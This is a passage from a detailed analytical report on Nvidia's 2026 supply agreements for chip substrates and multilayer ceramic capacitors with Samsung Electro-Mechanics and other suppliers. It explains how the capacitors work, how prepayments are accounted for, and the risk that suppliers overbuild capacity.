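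Neither company has said whether the Nvidia lines are part of this plan or additional to it. Most likely, the two overlap in Sejong, while Busan is additional.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics' September plan divides the whole 6.78 trillion won between Sejong and Vietnam, leaving nothing for Busan. But the Nvidia agreement includes dedicated production in Busan, and on the October call the company listed Busan among the sites where it was expanding FC-BGA capacity. The money for Busan must therefore be in addition to the September budget, unless the company has since redistributed that budget.

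For Sejong, however, the evidence suggests that the agreement does not add a second project. On the call, Kim presented the customers' financial support and long-term contracts as the basis for the current expansion in Sejong, Busan and Vietnam, and said that the company was still considering when to expand further and by how much. That statement would be odd if the company had just agreed to a second project in Sejong costing trillions of won.

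Maeil's figures, if right, also fit this reading. The 3.7 trillion won from Nvidia and Tesla would cover 87% of the 4.27 trillion planned for Sejong, and Nvidia's part alone would cover 61%. If the money were additional, spending on substrates in Sejong would reach almost 8 trillion won. It seems more plausible that the money is part of the planned amount, though customers would then be paying for nearly the whole site expansion, which would be unusually generous to a supplier. The company may also have counted only its own share in the September figure, in which case the customers' money would increase the total without creating a separate project.

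If the new Sejong line starts mass production in September 2028, it can contribute for at most four months of that year, and new lines usually begin well below full output. The available wording of the 2028 forecast could refer to a substantial share of the company's production over the whole year, or only to the capacity allocated to Nvidia at the end of it. In the first case, most of Nvidia's share would have to come from Busan, from upgraded lines in Sejong, or from capacity that other customers now use. In the second, the new line could supply much more of it.

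### Results and analysts' readings

Samsung Electro-Mechanics negotiated from a strong position. Its substrate division had sales of 771.6 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, up 37% from a year earlier. Sales rose to 939 billion won in the third quarter, up 58% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. *삼성전기, 3분기 영업이익 6910억원⋯매출·이익 '역대 최대'* (황, 2026) attributes the third-quarter growth to substrates for server processors, AI accelerators and network equipment. The quarter ended three weeks before the Nvidia announcement, so none of that growth came from the new lines.

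Profit rose much faster than sales. The regulatory filing covers January to September:

| Substrate division, first nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,657.2 billion won | 2,435.7 billion won |
| Operating margin | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| Share of the company's operating profit | 13.0% | 26.2% |

Operating profit for the nine months was 369.4 billion won, more than four times that of the same period of 2025. The average selling price of package substrates rose by 28.1% and sales rose by 47%, so the price increase explains more than half of the growth, and the volume sold grew by roughly 15%. These estimates are approximate because the average price also rises when a company sells a larger share of expensive products, even at unchanged prices.

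The division also paid 26% more on average for copper-clad laminate (the copper-covered sheet used for substrate cores) and prepreg (glass cloth soaked in partly hardened resin). These materials are only part of its costs, so a similar percentage increase in selling prices brought in more money than the increase in material costs. Fuller factories probably helped too, by spreading the cost of buildings and machines over more substrates.

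The brokerage iM Securities focused on Nvidia's willingness to help pay for the expansion. According to 권, the brokerage thought this showed that demand could be foreseen as far ahead as 2028 and that Nvidia took the possibility of a shortage seriously. The second point is more convincing, because a buyer that could easily find substrates elsewhere would have little reason to spend its own money on a supplier's factory. The first depends partly on terms that the companies have kept private. Samsung Electro-Mechanics can count on sales if Nvidia has promised to buy a certain volume. If Nvidia has only helped to pay for the machines, its contribution is strong evidence of what it expects to need, but it could still order less.

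张 thought the October agreements could together bring real relief to the supply of AI hardware between 2027 and 2028. A week later, Samsung Electro-Mechanics told investors that it expected substrates to become even scarcer in 2027, as 이데일리's *2027년, 1분기부터 매 분기 큰 폭 성장…역대 최대 실적 전망* (2026) reports. The company has an interest in making its products sound scarce, but its production timetable supports the forecast for 2027. Its new output starts in stages that year, and the main Sejong line starts only in late 2028, so these factories are much more likely to ease supply towards the end of 张's period than at the beginning.

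Samsung Electro-Mechanics also expects the average price of its advanced substrates to keep rising for some time. Whether Nvidia will pay those higher prices depends on how the agreement sets them. A customer that helps build a factory might negotiate a fixed price or a discount. Samsung Electro-Mechanics would then gain steadier orders and cheaper construction but earn less from each substrate than it could by selling at the market price.

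## The November 2026 amendment and the capacitors

Four weeks after announcing the substrate agreement, Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics amended it. Nvidia published its account on 17 November, in a release that also covered new deals with the Taiwanese companies Kinsus and SPIL. Samsung Electro-Mechanics published a more detailed account the next day, and several of its main points are missing from Nvidia's. Colette Kress announced the new agreements as interim chief executive because Jensen Huang, according to Nvidia, had resigned from the post on 12 November.

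### Two accounts of one amendment

Nvidia's account is two sentences long. Nvidia wrote that the companies changed their substrate contract "to improve operational capabilities at existing factories" so that Nvidia can produce more of its computing platforms. The release also mentions new manufacturing capacity, but in a sentence about both Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and it gives details of an expansion only for Kinsus.

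Samsung Electro-Mechanics also said it plans to run its existing lines in Sejong and Busan more efficiently, keep quality high and respond faster when demand changes. It then went further than Nvidia on four points.

| Point | Nvidia, 17 November | Samsung Electro-Mechanics, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Better operations at existing factories | Yes | Yes, in Sejong and Busan |
| More substrates for next-generation GPUs | Only a general reference to higher production | Yes |
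| Further funding from Nvidia | No mention | Under review, no amount |
| MLCCs | Only in a quotation from Samsung Electro-Mechanics' chief executive | Part of the collaboration |
| Full-scale mass production from 2029 | No mention | Yes |

Nvidia probably saw the Korean announcement in advance, because its head of operations, Shoquist, supplied a quotation for it. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to dispute the extra points. But Shoquist's statement, quoted in Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Nvidia strengthen collaboration on AI infrastructure* (2026), refers only to "our substrate supply partnership" and does not commit Nvidia to any of those points.

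The further funding is the least settled point. Nam lists it as part of the expanded partnership but then writes that Nvidia is only considering it, which is the safer version. 배 (2026), in the Busan Ilbo's *'엔비디아' 계약에 삼성전기 생산 확장*, reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics could not yet give the amount of Nvidia's support, the size of the expansion or the number of new staff because it still had to discuss them.

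The 2029 date is also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics Adds MLCCs to Nvidia's AI Partnership* (2026) notes that the company did not explain how full-scale production from 2029 fits with October's delivery schedule and its forecast for 2028. 2029 may be the first full year of the new Sejong line, which is due to start in September 2028.

However, *삼성전기·엔비디아, GPU용 기판 협력 확대…추가 자금 지원 검토* (배 and 권, 2026) connects the date to the additional money, which would pay for new buildings and advanced equipment. On that reading, full-scale production in 2029 depends on funding that Nvidia has not yet promised. The money could also go beyond the September expansion plan. *삼성전기, AI 서버용 MLCC·인덕터 2900억 공급계약⋯올해 누적 3.6조* (황, 2026) reported in September, before the Nvidia agreement became public, that the Sejong investment already relied on financial support from customers.

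Nam writes that the companies included the capacitors (MLCCs) in the supply agreement, while Evertiq's version of the announcement says they are expanding "the scope of their collaboration". Companies can collaborate on a part without either promising to buy it. EconoTimes found no volumes, prices or delivery schedule for the capacitors in the Korean announcement. Until the companies publish these details, the capacitor part of the deal looks more like a plan to do business than an order.

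The companies have also not said whether Nvidia would receive the capacitors separately or inside the substrates. In October, *삼성전기, 엔비디아와 생산능력 확충···AI 기판 새 거점 세운다* (이, 2026) reported that the Nvidia substrates would use a next-generation process that draws on Samsung Electro-Mechanics' MLCC technology. Capacitors may therefore have been part of the project from the start.

### How an MLCC works

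A capacitor consists of two conducting plates with an insulator between them. When a power supply applies a voltage, charge collects on the plates. If the voltage starts to fall, some of that charge flows back out and slows the fall. Capacitance, measured in farads, is the amount of charge a capacitor holds per volt.

A capacitor holds more charge when its plates are larger or closer together. Manufacturers of multilayer ceramic capacitors use both effects by printing metal electrodes onto very thin ceramic sheets, stacking hundreds of sheets and firing the stack into a solid block. Alternate electrodes connect to opposite ends of the block, so the layers act as hundreds of small capacitors connected in parallel.

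Suppose each ceramic layer is 1 micrometre thick, the electrodes overlap over half a square millimetre, and the ceramic stores 2,000 times as much charge as empty space would. Each layer then has a capacitance of about 9 billionths of a farad, and 500 layers give 4.4 microfarads (millionths of a farad) in a part smaller than a grain of rice. Halving the thickness of the ceramic and electrodes would double each layer's capacitance and fit twice as many layers in the same block, so it would store four times the charge. Much of the competition between MLCC makers is therefore about producing thinner layers without defects.

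### Why an accelerator needs so many

AI accelerators run at a low voltage and so need a very large current. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. The current it needs can also jump within nanoseconds (billionths of a second) when thousands of arithmetic units that were waiting for data start calculating together.

The voltage regulator, the circuit that supplies the chip, cannot react that fast. Until it catches up, the chip draws more current than the regulator delivers and the voltage falls, which engineers call voltage droop. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a deep enough droop causes calculation errors. Designers can guard against it by running the chip at a higher voltage all the time, which wastes power, or at a lower speed, which reduces performance.

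Capacitors near the chip supply the missing current in the meantime. The capacitance they need is

C = I × t / ΔV

where I is the extra current, t is the time the capacitors have to supply it, and ΔV is the permitted voltage drop. Assume that demand jumps by 200 amperes, the regulator needs one microsecond (a millionth of a second) to respond, and the voltage may fall by 0.04 volts, or 5% of 0.8. The capacitors then need 200 × 0.000001 / 0.04 = 0.005 farads, or 5,000 microfarads. If each MLCC contributes 10 microfarads in use, the accelerator needs 500 of them.

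The example covers one supply voltage and one jump in current. A real system also has memory, general-purpose processors, network chips and power converters, each with its own capacitors. *삼성전기, 글로벌 대형기업과 2900억원 규모 MLCC 공급계약* (황, 2026) puts the number of MLCCs in an AI server rack at up to 600,000. In a rack with 72 accelerators, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, that would be more than 8,000 per accelerator.

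### Why the capacitors have to be close

The formula treats the capacitors as able to release their charge instantly, but every connection has some inductance, which opposes changes in current. This causes a voltage drop equal to the inductance multiplied by the current's rate of change. If the 200 amperes arrive over 10 nanoseconds, an inductance of only 2 picohenries (trillionths of a henry, the unit of inductance) causes a drop of 0.04 volts, the most permitted.

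A single MLCC and its connections might have an inductance of 500 picohenries. Connecting 500 of them in parallel reduces this to about 1 picohenry, because the current divides among them. This is one reason designers use many small capacitors rather than a few large ones. But current from the circuit board also has to pass through the solder balls and the substrate, and extra capacitors on the board don't shorten that route.

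Designers therefore place capacitors at several distances from the chip. The circuit board has room for many MLCCs, so it holds the largest store of charge, which supplies current until the regulator responds. Other capacitors sit on the package substrate, either beside the chips or on the underside among the solder balls. They hold less charge but deliver it sooner. Some capacitors are even closer, inside the substrate, and tiny ones built into the chip itself handle the shortest jumps in current.

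The nearest capacitors can be small because they supply the current alone only briefly. With the same 200 amperes and 0.04 volts, a group that has to supply the current for 10 nanoseconds needs 50 microfarads, a hundredth of what the full microsecond requires.

### Putting capacitors inside the substrate

An embedded capacitor can sit directly below the processor, so its current only has to travel up through the substrate. A capacitor on the surface has to be placed around the chips, often centimetres from the part of the processor that needs the current. Embedding also frees space on both faces of the substrate for chips and solder balls.

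With less droop, designers can lower the operating voltage. The power a chip uses for switching rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.80 to 0.78 volts would cut that power by about 5%. That would save up to 50 watts on a 1,000-watt accelerator, and a data centre may have tens of thousands of accelerators.

However, embedding the capacitors makes manufacturing more difficult. The manufacturer cuts cavities in the core, places a capacitor in each one, fills the gaps with resin and then drills microvias that must land on the capacitor's small terminals. The filled surface has to be flat enough for fine wiring. The ceramic also expands at a different rate from the materials around it, which can crack the connections or make a large package bend more. Each cavity also takes up space that could have held copper-plated holes to carry power and signals through the core.

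Since one faulty capacitor ruins the whole substrate, even rare faults are expensive. If a substrate contains 100 capacitors and each has a 99.9% chance of being sound and correctly connected, about 90% of substrates get through this step without a fault. At 99.99%, about 99% do. The manufacturer also embeds the capacitors before it adds most of the wiring, so if it finds a fault only in the final test, all the later work is wasted.

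권 reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics can embed both MLCCs and silicon capacitors. Making both the substrate and the capacitors should help the company, because its engineers can adjust the thickness and terminals of one to suit the other. Buying them together would also make it harder for Nvidia to switch substrate suppliers, since a new supplier would have to match the embedded capacitors as well as the wiring.

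### Ceramic and silicon capacitors

A silicon capacitor does the same job as an MLCC, but manufacturers build it on a silicon wafer using chipmaking methods. A common design has deep, narrow trenches etched into the silicon and lined with thin insulating and conducting films. The trench walls provide a large plate area in a part thin enough to fit into gaps too shallow for an MLCC.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics' silicon capacitors go inside the packages of GPUs and high-bandwidth memory. When the company announced its first large contract for them in May, it said their resistance and inductance were less than a hundredth of a conventional MLCC's (Samsung Electro-Mechanics, 2026). That allows them to respond to faster changes. Their capacitance is also steadier than that of many ceramic types, which lose some capacitance as voltage or temperature rises.

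MLCCs cost less than silicon capacitors for the same amount of stored charge, so silicon capacitors are unlikely to replace them on circuit boards. An accelerator can use silicon capacitors for the fastest jumps in current and MLCCs for the longer ones. The November announcement refers only to MLCCs.

### Samsung Electro-Mechanics' place in the market

Nam reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics has an estimated 40% of the market for AI-server MLCCs, but doesn't say who made the estimate. It appears to come from the company, which claimed a share of more than 40% in a September statement (Samsung Electro-Mechanics, 2026). The company also said that an AI server uses over ten times as many MLCCs as a general server. That is plausible given how much more power AI servers use, but neither number has an independent source.

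Samsung Electro-Mechanics' main rivals in capacitors are the Japanese companies Murata Manufacturing, Taiyo Yuden and TDK. Murata is the largest MLCC maker overall and also produces silicon capacitors. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is unusual in making both capacitors and large processor substrates, which is why its chief executive, Chang Duck-hyun, calls it a "total solution provider".

Samsung Electro-Mechanics has been signing long-term capacitor contracts since May. They include the $210 million order of October 2026, which is equal to 2.5% of the previous year's sales, according to *Samsung Electro-Mechanics lands $210 mil. MLCC supply deal* (Lee, 2026). The amounts below come from *삼성전기, AI 부품 장기계약 4조원 '육박'⋯내년부터 공급 본격화* (황, 2026), except for the last contract, whose amount comes from *삼성전기, AI 서버용 MLCC 8793억원 수주⋯올해 장기계약 5.18조원* (황, 2026).

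| Announced in 2026 | Product | Value | Supply period |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Silicon capacitors | 1,557 billion won | 2027 and 2028 |
| June | MLCCs | 454 billion won | 2027 |
| July | MLCCs | 295.1 billion won | From 2027 |
| 1 September | MLCCs | 1,072.2 billion won | 2027 |
| 29 September | MLCCs and inductors | 285 billion won | 2027 |
| 6 October | MLCCs (the $210 million order) | 285.6 billion won | 2027 |
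| 30 October | MLCCs | 879.3 billion won | 21 December 2026 to 21 December 2027 |

One of the contracts includes inductors, which are coils that smooth the current from a voltage regulator. Including the memory-substrate contract of 19 October, the total is about 5.18 trillion won, which matches the figure in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics' long-term deals top KRW5 trillion* (Wang, 2026). That is 46% of the company's 2025 sales, although almost all of the deliveries fall in 2027 and 2028.

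These orders suggest that the market is growing faster than Goldman Sachs forecast. Samsung Electro-Mechanics cites the bank's forecast that the market will grow from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $5.8 billion in 2030. Steady growth would put it at about $2.5 billion in 2027. The five contracts for MLCCs alone come to 2.99 trillion won, or roughly $2.2 billion at the exchange rate of late October, which would be nearly 90% of the market forecast for 2027. If the company's share stays near 40%, the market that year would have to be about $5.6 billion, close to what Goldman Sachs expected for 2030. Goldman Sachs may define the market more narrowly, but more likely demand and prices have risen faster than it expected.

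Prices are rising. 황's October article cites a TrendForce forecast that Samsung Electro-Mechanics' fourth-quarter increases would average 10 to 20% for X6S capacitors, which are used in AI servers and work at up to 105°C. TrendForce expected increases of 25 to 30% for X5R capacitors, which are used in consumer devices and work at up to 85°C. Samsung Electro-Mechanics expects the MLCC capacitance needed to power AI chips to roughly double every year. It has signed or is negotiating long-term contracts with about 50 customers, and Nam reports that some have begun committing money to help it expand.

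Nvidia may already be one of the unnamed buyers. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics wins $780 mil. AI server capacitor contract* (2026), industry observers believed that the customer for the record September contract was a major AI chip company, which could also be AMD or Broadcom. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics bags $294 mil. MLCC supply deal with US Big Tech* (Nam, 2026) identifies the June buyer as a large American technology company, so the demand does not come from chip designers alone. If Nvidia had no long-term MLCC contract before November, it would have had to compete for the capacity these customers had left.

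## Nvidia's deals with other substrate makers and who carries the risk

In October and November 2026, Nvidia announced expansion plans with four substrate makers: Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Ibiden of Japan, and Unimicron and Kinsus of Taiwan. All four are building to supply Nvidia, whose orders could still change, and Nvidia takes on part of that risk through the money it provides.

### The 2.5-times target

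Nvidia wants 2.5 times its current substrate capacity within three years, or about 36% growth a year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026) ties the target to the October agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Ibiden and Unimicron. The Kinsus deal came later, so Kinsus's new lines could take Nvidia past the target or make up for delays elsewhere.

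Sources disagree about whose capacity the target covers. 杨 says it covers the substrates Nvidia needs for its own products. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, applies it to the three suppliers' capacity, which would be a much larger expansion because all three also make substrates for other chip companies. 杨's version is more likely, since Nvidia can plan its own supply but has no say in how much its suppliers build for AMD or Intel.

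Reaching the target may not give Nvidia 2.5 times as many accelerators. 杨 relays the target without a unit. If Nvidia measures capacity in square metres, the same capacity will yield fewer substrates as they get larger. Edaily estimated that chips such as Feynman, due in 2028, will need three to five times the substrate area of 2026 products. At three times the area, 2.5 times the capacity would produce 83% as many substrates as today, and at five times the area, half as many. Each package would contain more processing power, so Nvidia could still sell more computing with fewer packages.

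### The four suppliers compared

Most of the new capacity arrives in 2028. The dates and increases below are from 杨 and NVIDIA's November release, and the location of Unimicron's plant is from Wang.

| Supplier | Site | Nvidia's funding | Planned increase | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Ono, Japan | Multibillion-dollar prepayment | Plant to reach 3 times its current capacity | Ramp from first quarter of 2028 |
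| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Sejong and Busan, South Korea | Joint funding, form not stated | No multiple given | Deliveries from 2026 |
| Unimicron | Guangfu plant, Hsinchu, Taiwan | Capacity-reservation agreement | No multiple given | From second quarter of 2027, full output by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus | Youth campus, Taoyuan, Taiwan | Not stated | More than 3.5 times its current capacity for Nvidia | Production from second half of 2027, added capacity in third quarter of 2028 |

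Wang writes that Nvidia is prepaying all three October suppliers, whereas 杨 mentions prepayment only for Ibiden. Wang may well be right about Unimicron, because a customer that reserves capacity usually pays something for it. If Wang is also right about Samsung Electro-Mechanics, the "joint funding" in the Korean agreement is an advance that Nvidia will recover through purchases.

Wang and 杨 say that Unimicron will expand its "KF substrate" capacity. KF probably stands for Kuang Fu, an older spelling of Guangfu, so the name would refer to the factory rather than a special type of substrate. Wang adds that Nvidia is reportedly also backing Unimicron's Hukou plant, which Unimicron bought from the tyre maker Bridgestone in September for more than NT$10 billion (about $308 million).

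In late October, Wang reported that Nvidia was also discussing capacity with Kinsus, Nan Ya PCB, AT&S and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese group Zhen Ding. The Kinsus agreement came three weeks later, which makes the rest of the report more credible, and similar deals could follow.

Ibiden has other plans for Ono that are separate from the tripling there. *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ibiden's board has approved 171.5 billion yen (about $1.07 billion) to expand GPU substrate production at the existing Ono plant, with first output in fiscal 2030. Japanese companies' fiscal 2030 normally starts in April of that year, after Nvidia's three-year period has ended, so this investment cannot help Nvidia meet the target. Ibiden also intends to build four more buildings in Ono, at about 500 billion yen each, that would open after 2030, but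 its board has not yet approved the money for them.

### Why the multiples do not add up to a total

The total increase from a tripling at Ibiden and a 3.5-fold increase at Kinsus can't be calculated without each maker's starting volume. If Kinsus now supplies 2% of Nvidia's substrates, growing to 3.5 times that volume would add only 5% to Nvidia's present supply. If it supplies 20%, the same growth would add 50%.

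To reach its target, Nvidia must increase its present supply by 150%. If the Ono plant now provides 30% of that supply, tripling its output would add 60%, and the other suppliers would have to add the remaining 90%. If Ono provides 60%, they would have to add only 30%. Faisal reports that Ibiden is believed to have more than half of the world market for high-performance AI substrates, so its share of Nvidia's supply may be large. But Ibiden has other plants, and Ono's share is not public.

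The multiples also have different baselines. Ibiden's covers a whole plant, regardless of which customers it serves, while Kinsus's covers only capacity reserved for Nvidia. Nvidia's description of the Kinsus expansion, "by more than 3.5x over current levels", could even mean 4.5 times the present capacity.

The tripling of capacity at Ibiden may start from a low baseline. The Ono plant opened in October 2025, and Ibiden planned to have it at half of its intended capacity by March 2026. If it was still at half in October 2026, completing the original plan would double its capacity, and only the last third of the tripled capacity would go beyond what Ibiden had already intended to build.

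### The packaging and testing agreements

Beyond substrates, Nvidia is reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain through 2028, according to Uko (2026) in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Amkor plans to increase its interposer capacity in South Korea by more than 300% by the end of 2028. Nvidia puts its July and October agreements with Amkor, which cover Arizona and South Korea, at a combined total of nearly $3 billion. 赵, in *英伟达“柏林GTC”对供应链的影响*, cites a Bank of America report that assigns $3 billion to the Korean interposer project alone. Nvidia's total is more reliable, and the July agreement accounts for $1.5 billion of it, which leaves only about half for October. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese chip-testing company, is getting a $1.1 billion prepayment for a US site that should start mass production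 in April 2027, according to 张. SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, plans to make 15 times as many optical engines, which convert electrical signals into light, by mid-2027 and to double that by the end of 2028. In November Nvidia added multibillion-dollar funding for new SPIL packaging lines by mid-2029.

### How a prepayment works

A prepayment to reserve capacity often arrives before the supplier has bought the machines, so the supplier doesn't have to borrow the money for them. On $2 billion at 5% interest, that saves $100 million a year. The customer usually gets the prepayment back through a deduction from the price of each delivery.

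Neither company's profit changes when Nvidia makes a prepayment. Nvidia exchanges cash for the right to future substrates, which it records as an asset. The supplier records the cash and an equal liability, because it now owes deliveries. With each shipment, the supplier converts part of that liability into revenue, and Nvidia moves the same amount from its prepayment asset into the cost of its inventory. That cost reduces Nvidia's profit only when it sells the finished product.

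A simplified example shows what happens if orders fall. Nvidia advances $2 billion towards a production line that costs $3 billion, and the supplier pays the other $1 billion. Under the contract, Nvidia deducts 20% from every invoice, so it recovers its advance after buying $10 billion of substrates. The supplier expects to earn back the cost of the line evenly over the same $10 billion of sales.

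Now suppose Nvidia stops ordering after $6 billion. It has recovered $1.2 billion of its advance, and $0.8 billion is outstanding. The supplier has earned back $1.8 billion of the line's cost and still has $1.2 billion to recover. If the supplier may keep the outstanding advance, Nvidia loses $0.8 billion and the supplier loses $0.4 billion. If the supplier has to refund it, Nvidia loses nothing and the supplier loses the full $1.2 billion, unless it finds another buyer for the line's output.

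Who carries most of the risk therefore depends on the refund terms. A contract can also set a minimum purchase. Nvidia would then have to pay for the remaining $4 billion of substrates even if it didn't need them, so the supplier would be almost fully protected. Neither 杨 nor 张 gives such terms for Ibiden's prepayment.

Nvidia also takes a risk on the supplier. If a factory opens late or has poor yields, Nvidia has cash tied up in it and too few substrates to finish its accelerators. Contracts can provide for penalties or refunds, but Nvidia would still need the missing substrates, which would be hard to find elsewhere in a shortage.

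Nvidia sometimes provides packaging and testing companies with machines as well as cash. According to the Bank of America report that 赵 relays, Nvidia consigns equipment to these companies, which means it places machines in their factories but still owns them. If demand falls, Nvidia bears the machines' loss of value. The bank concludes that prepayments and consigned equipment transfer the risk of expansion to Nvidia. This is too strong as a general rule for prepayments, because a refundable prepayment would leave most of that risk with the supplier.

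A "multibillion-dollar" prepayment to Ibiden means at least $2 billion, or about 316 billion yen. According to Chiang, Ibiden expects revenue of 565 billion yen and net profit of 89 billion yen in the fiscal year to March 2027, so the prepayment equals at least 56% of a year's revenue and more than three years' profit. Nvidia, by contrast, earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or $2 billion in less than three days.

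### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have grown much faster than its sales. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's 17 November filing, puts them at $390 billion. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* gives $279 billion for the previous quarter. A year earlier, the total was $50.3 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha.

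The table compares these commitments with the cost of the products Nvidia sells, to show how far ahead the company has committed itself. That cost is calculated from the revenue and gross margins in Nvidia's results.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue | Cost of products sold | Commitments as quarters of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
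| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

In October 2025, Nvidia's commitments equaled about ten months of costs at its rate of production then. A year later, they equaled more than three years of costs. Rapid growth would shorten that period. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter at a gross margin of 71 to 72%, which implies costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, the commitments would equal ten or eleven quarters of costs.

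Substrates are probably a small part of the $390 billion, which also includes memory, silicon and packaging. The total also doesn't show what Nvidia would owe if it cancelled, because some agreements may let it postpone or reduce its orders.

Nvidia's prepayments to suppliers are much smaller than its supply commitments. Nvidia had $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements in October 2025, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of that quarter's filing. In July 2026, it had $3.4 billion in prepaid expenses and other current assets and $15.7 billion in other long-term assets on its balance sheet (Nvidia, 2026). These two lines include advances to suppliers along with many unrelated items, so the advances were at most about $19 billion, or 7% of the supply commitments at the time.

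The same two lines totaled $11.5 billion in January 2026. Over the following six months, Nvidia put $6.5 billion of cash into prepaid expenses and other assets, but its cash flow statement does not show how much of that went to suppliers. The KYEC prepayment and the November agreements came later, so the amount has probably risen.

Nvidia has already written off commitments once. In the quarter to April 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations on the H20, a chip it had designed for China, because the American government began to require export licences for it. Game Industry Library reports that Nvidia's inventory provisions reached $3.6 billion in the first nine months of that fiscal year, up from $876 million a year earlier.

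A substrate line would hold its value better than the H20 stock did. Nvidia could not turn finished H20 chips into another product, but a factory can switch to substrates for a different chip if its machines can make the size and wiring that chip needs. A general fall in AI spending would be worse, because Nvidia would then have no other large product to use the line for. Data centres brought in about 93% of its revenue in the October quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

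Nvidia also has financial commitments to its customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. GfxSpeak lists up to $105 billion of credit support connected to a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Ohio. If AI companies ran short of money, Nvidia could lose sales, owe payments on their behalf and still have to pay for components, all at once. Writing off a tenth of its supply commitments would cost $39 billion, or about 60% of its profit in the October quarter.

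### The last boom and the danger of overbuilding

Substrate makers have built too much capacity before. In 2021 and early 2022, strong sales of PCs and servers left chip companies short of ABF substrates, and manufacturers ordered new production lines. PC sales then fell sharply in 2022. Lines already under construction continued to open after the substrate orders had gone, and the shortage became an oversupply.

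The effects lasted for years. Taiwanese substrate prices were still below their 2022 peak in May 2026. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' utilization was only 70% in 2025 and recovered to 89% in the first half of 2026, though these figures are a rough guide because they also cover memory substrates.

Lower utilization makes each substrate more expensive to make because a factory's largest costs, its buildings and machines, barely change with output. At 54% utilization, each substrate has to cover 1.67 times as much of those costs as it would at 90%. Suppliers with idle lines also tend to cut prices to attract orders, which further reduces their profit on each substrate.

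The 2.5-times target can be tested in the same way. Suppose the lines that serve Nvidia now run at 90% of capacity, and that capacity grows to 2.5 times its current level. Utilization would stay at 90% only if demand grew as much. If demand doubled, utilization would fall to 72%, close to Samsung Electro-Mechanics' level in 2025. If demand grew by half, it would fall to 54%. Nvidia could therefore grow at a healthy rate for three years and still leave its suppliers with too much capacity.

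However, demand growth would have to slow sharply for this to happen. Doubling in three years means growth of 26% a year, and Nvidia's revenue grew by 103% in the year to October 2026. Part of that growth came from more expensive products rather than more substrates. But larger packages would increase substrate demand even if Nvidia sold no more of them, an effect that was weaker for PCs in 2021.

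Most of the new capacity, including the Sejong line, becomes available within about nine months of 2028, so a glut before then looks unlikely. But any fall in demand in 2028 or 2029 would affect all four companies at the same time. Ibiden's plans for after 2030 are the most exposed, because they depend on demand that no customer can forecast with much confidence today.

### What shared costs protect against

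Customers now help pay for factories, so if suppliers overbuild, a collapse like the last one is less likely to ruin them. A supplier that has received $2 billion towards a $3 billion factory needs fewer sales to recover its own money. A customer that has paid in advance also has a reason to keep ordering, because it recovers its money only through deliveries.

The protection is limited, though. Wang's August article describes the current co-investment deals as a revival, which implies that customers also helped fund an earlier expansion. If that was the previous boom, their contributions did not prevent the slump.

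A prepayment also covers only the capacity it pays for. Suppliers sell many of their other substrates at market prices, and a glut would lower those too. Even on the reserved lines, Nvidia's advance reduces the cash it pays for later deliveries. In the example above, the supplier receives only $8 billion in cash on delivery for its $10 billion of substrates, because it received the other $2 billion in advance and has already spent it on machines.

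Prepayments may even encourage overbuilding, because a supplier that risks less of its own money can accept a project it would otherwise consider too uncertain. Nvidia also has reasons to reserve more capacity than it expects to need. Paying for some idle capacity costs it little compared with having accelerators held up by missing substrates, and the extra reservations can leave less capacity for AMD. Reservations that are sensible for Nvidia could therefore lead to too much capacity across the industry, particularly if its rivals also reserve extra.

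### AMD, Intel and the danger of depending on one buyer

Wang reports that Nvidia's rivals AMD, Intel and Broadcom are also placing orders with substrate makers and are willing to share the risk of expansion. Intel is the customer for the capacity that Ibiden plans to add from 2029.

This gives suppliers a choice of customers. According to Wang, they cannot commit all their resources to a single buyer while AI demand remains so uncertain, so they spread their capacity to avoid idle production lines if demand falls. Having more customers also strengthens their negotiating position, since a company that sells most of its output to Nvidia would find it hard to refuse a lower price or a late change to an order.

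Kinsus's new capacity and the Korean lines are both reserved for Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped ordering, a supplier would need Nvidia's permission, or an end to the contract, before it could sell the output to anyone else. A new customer would also have to qualify the substrates. The machines are fairly general, so the supplier could probably reuse most of them, but it might have months of low output while it switched customers.

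Having several customers helps a supplier most when their demand falls at different times. If Nvidia lost sales to AMD or to Broadcom's customers, the supplier could move capacity from one customer to another and lose little. But these companies sell AI processors to many of the same cloud providers, so a cut in those providers' spending would reduce orders from all of them. Intel offers more protection because it also sells processors for PCs and ordinary servers, though a fall in PC sales caused the last slump.

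### Nvidia's push for American production

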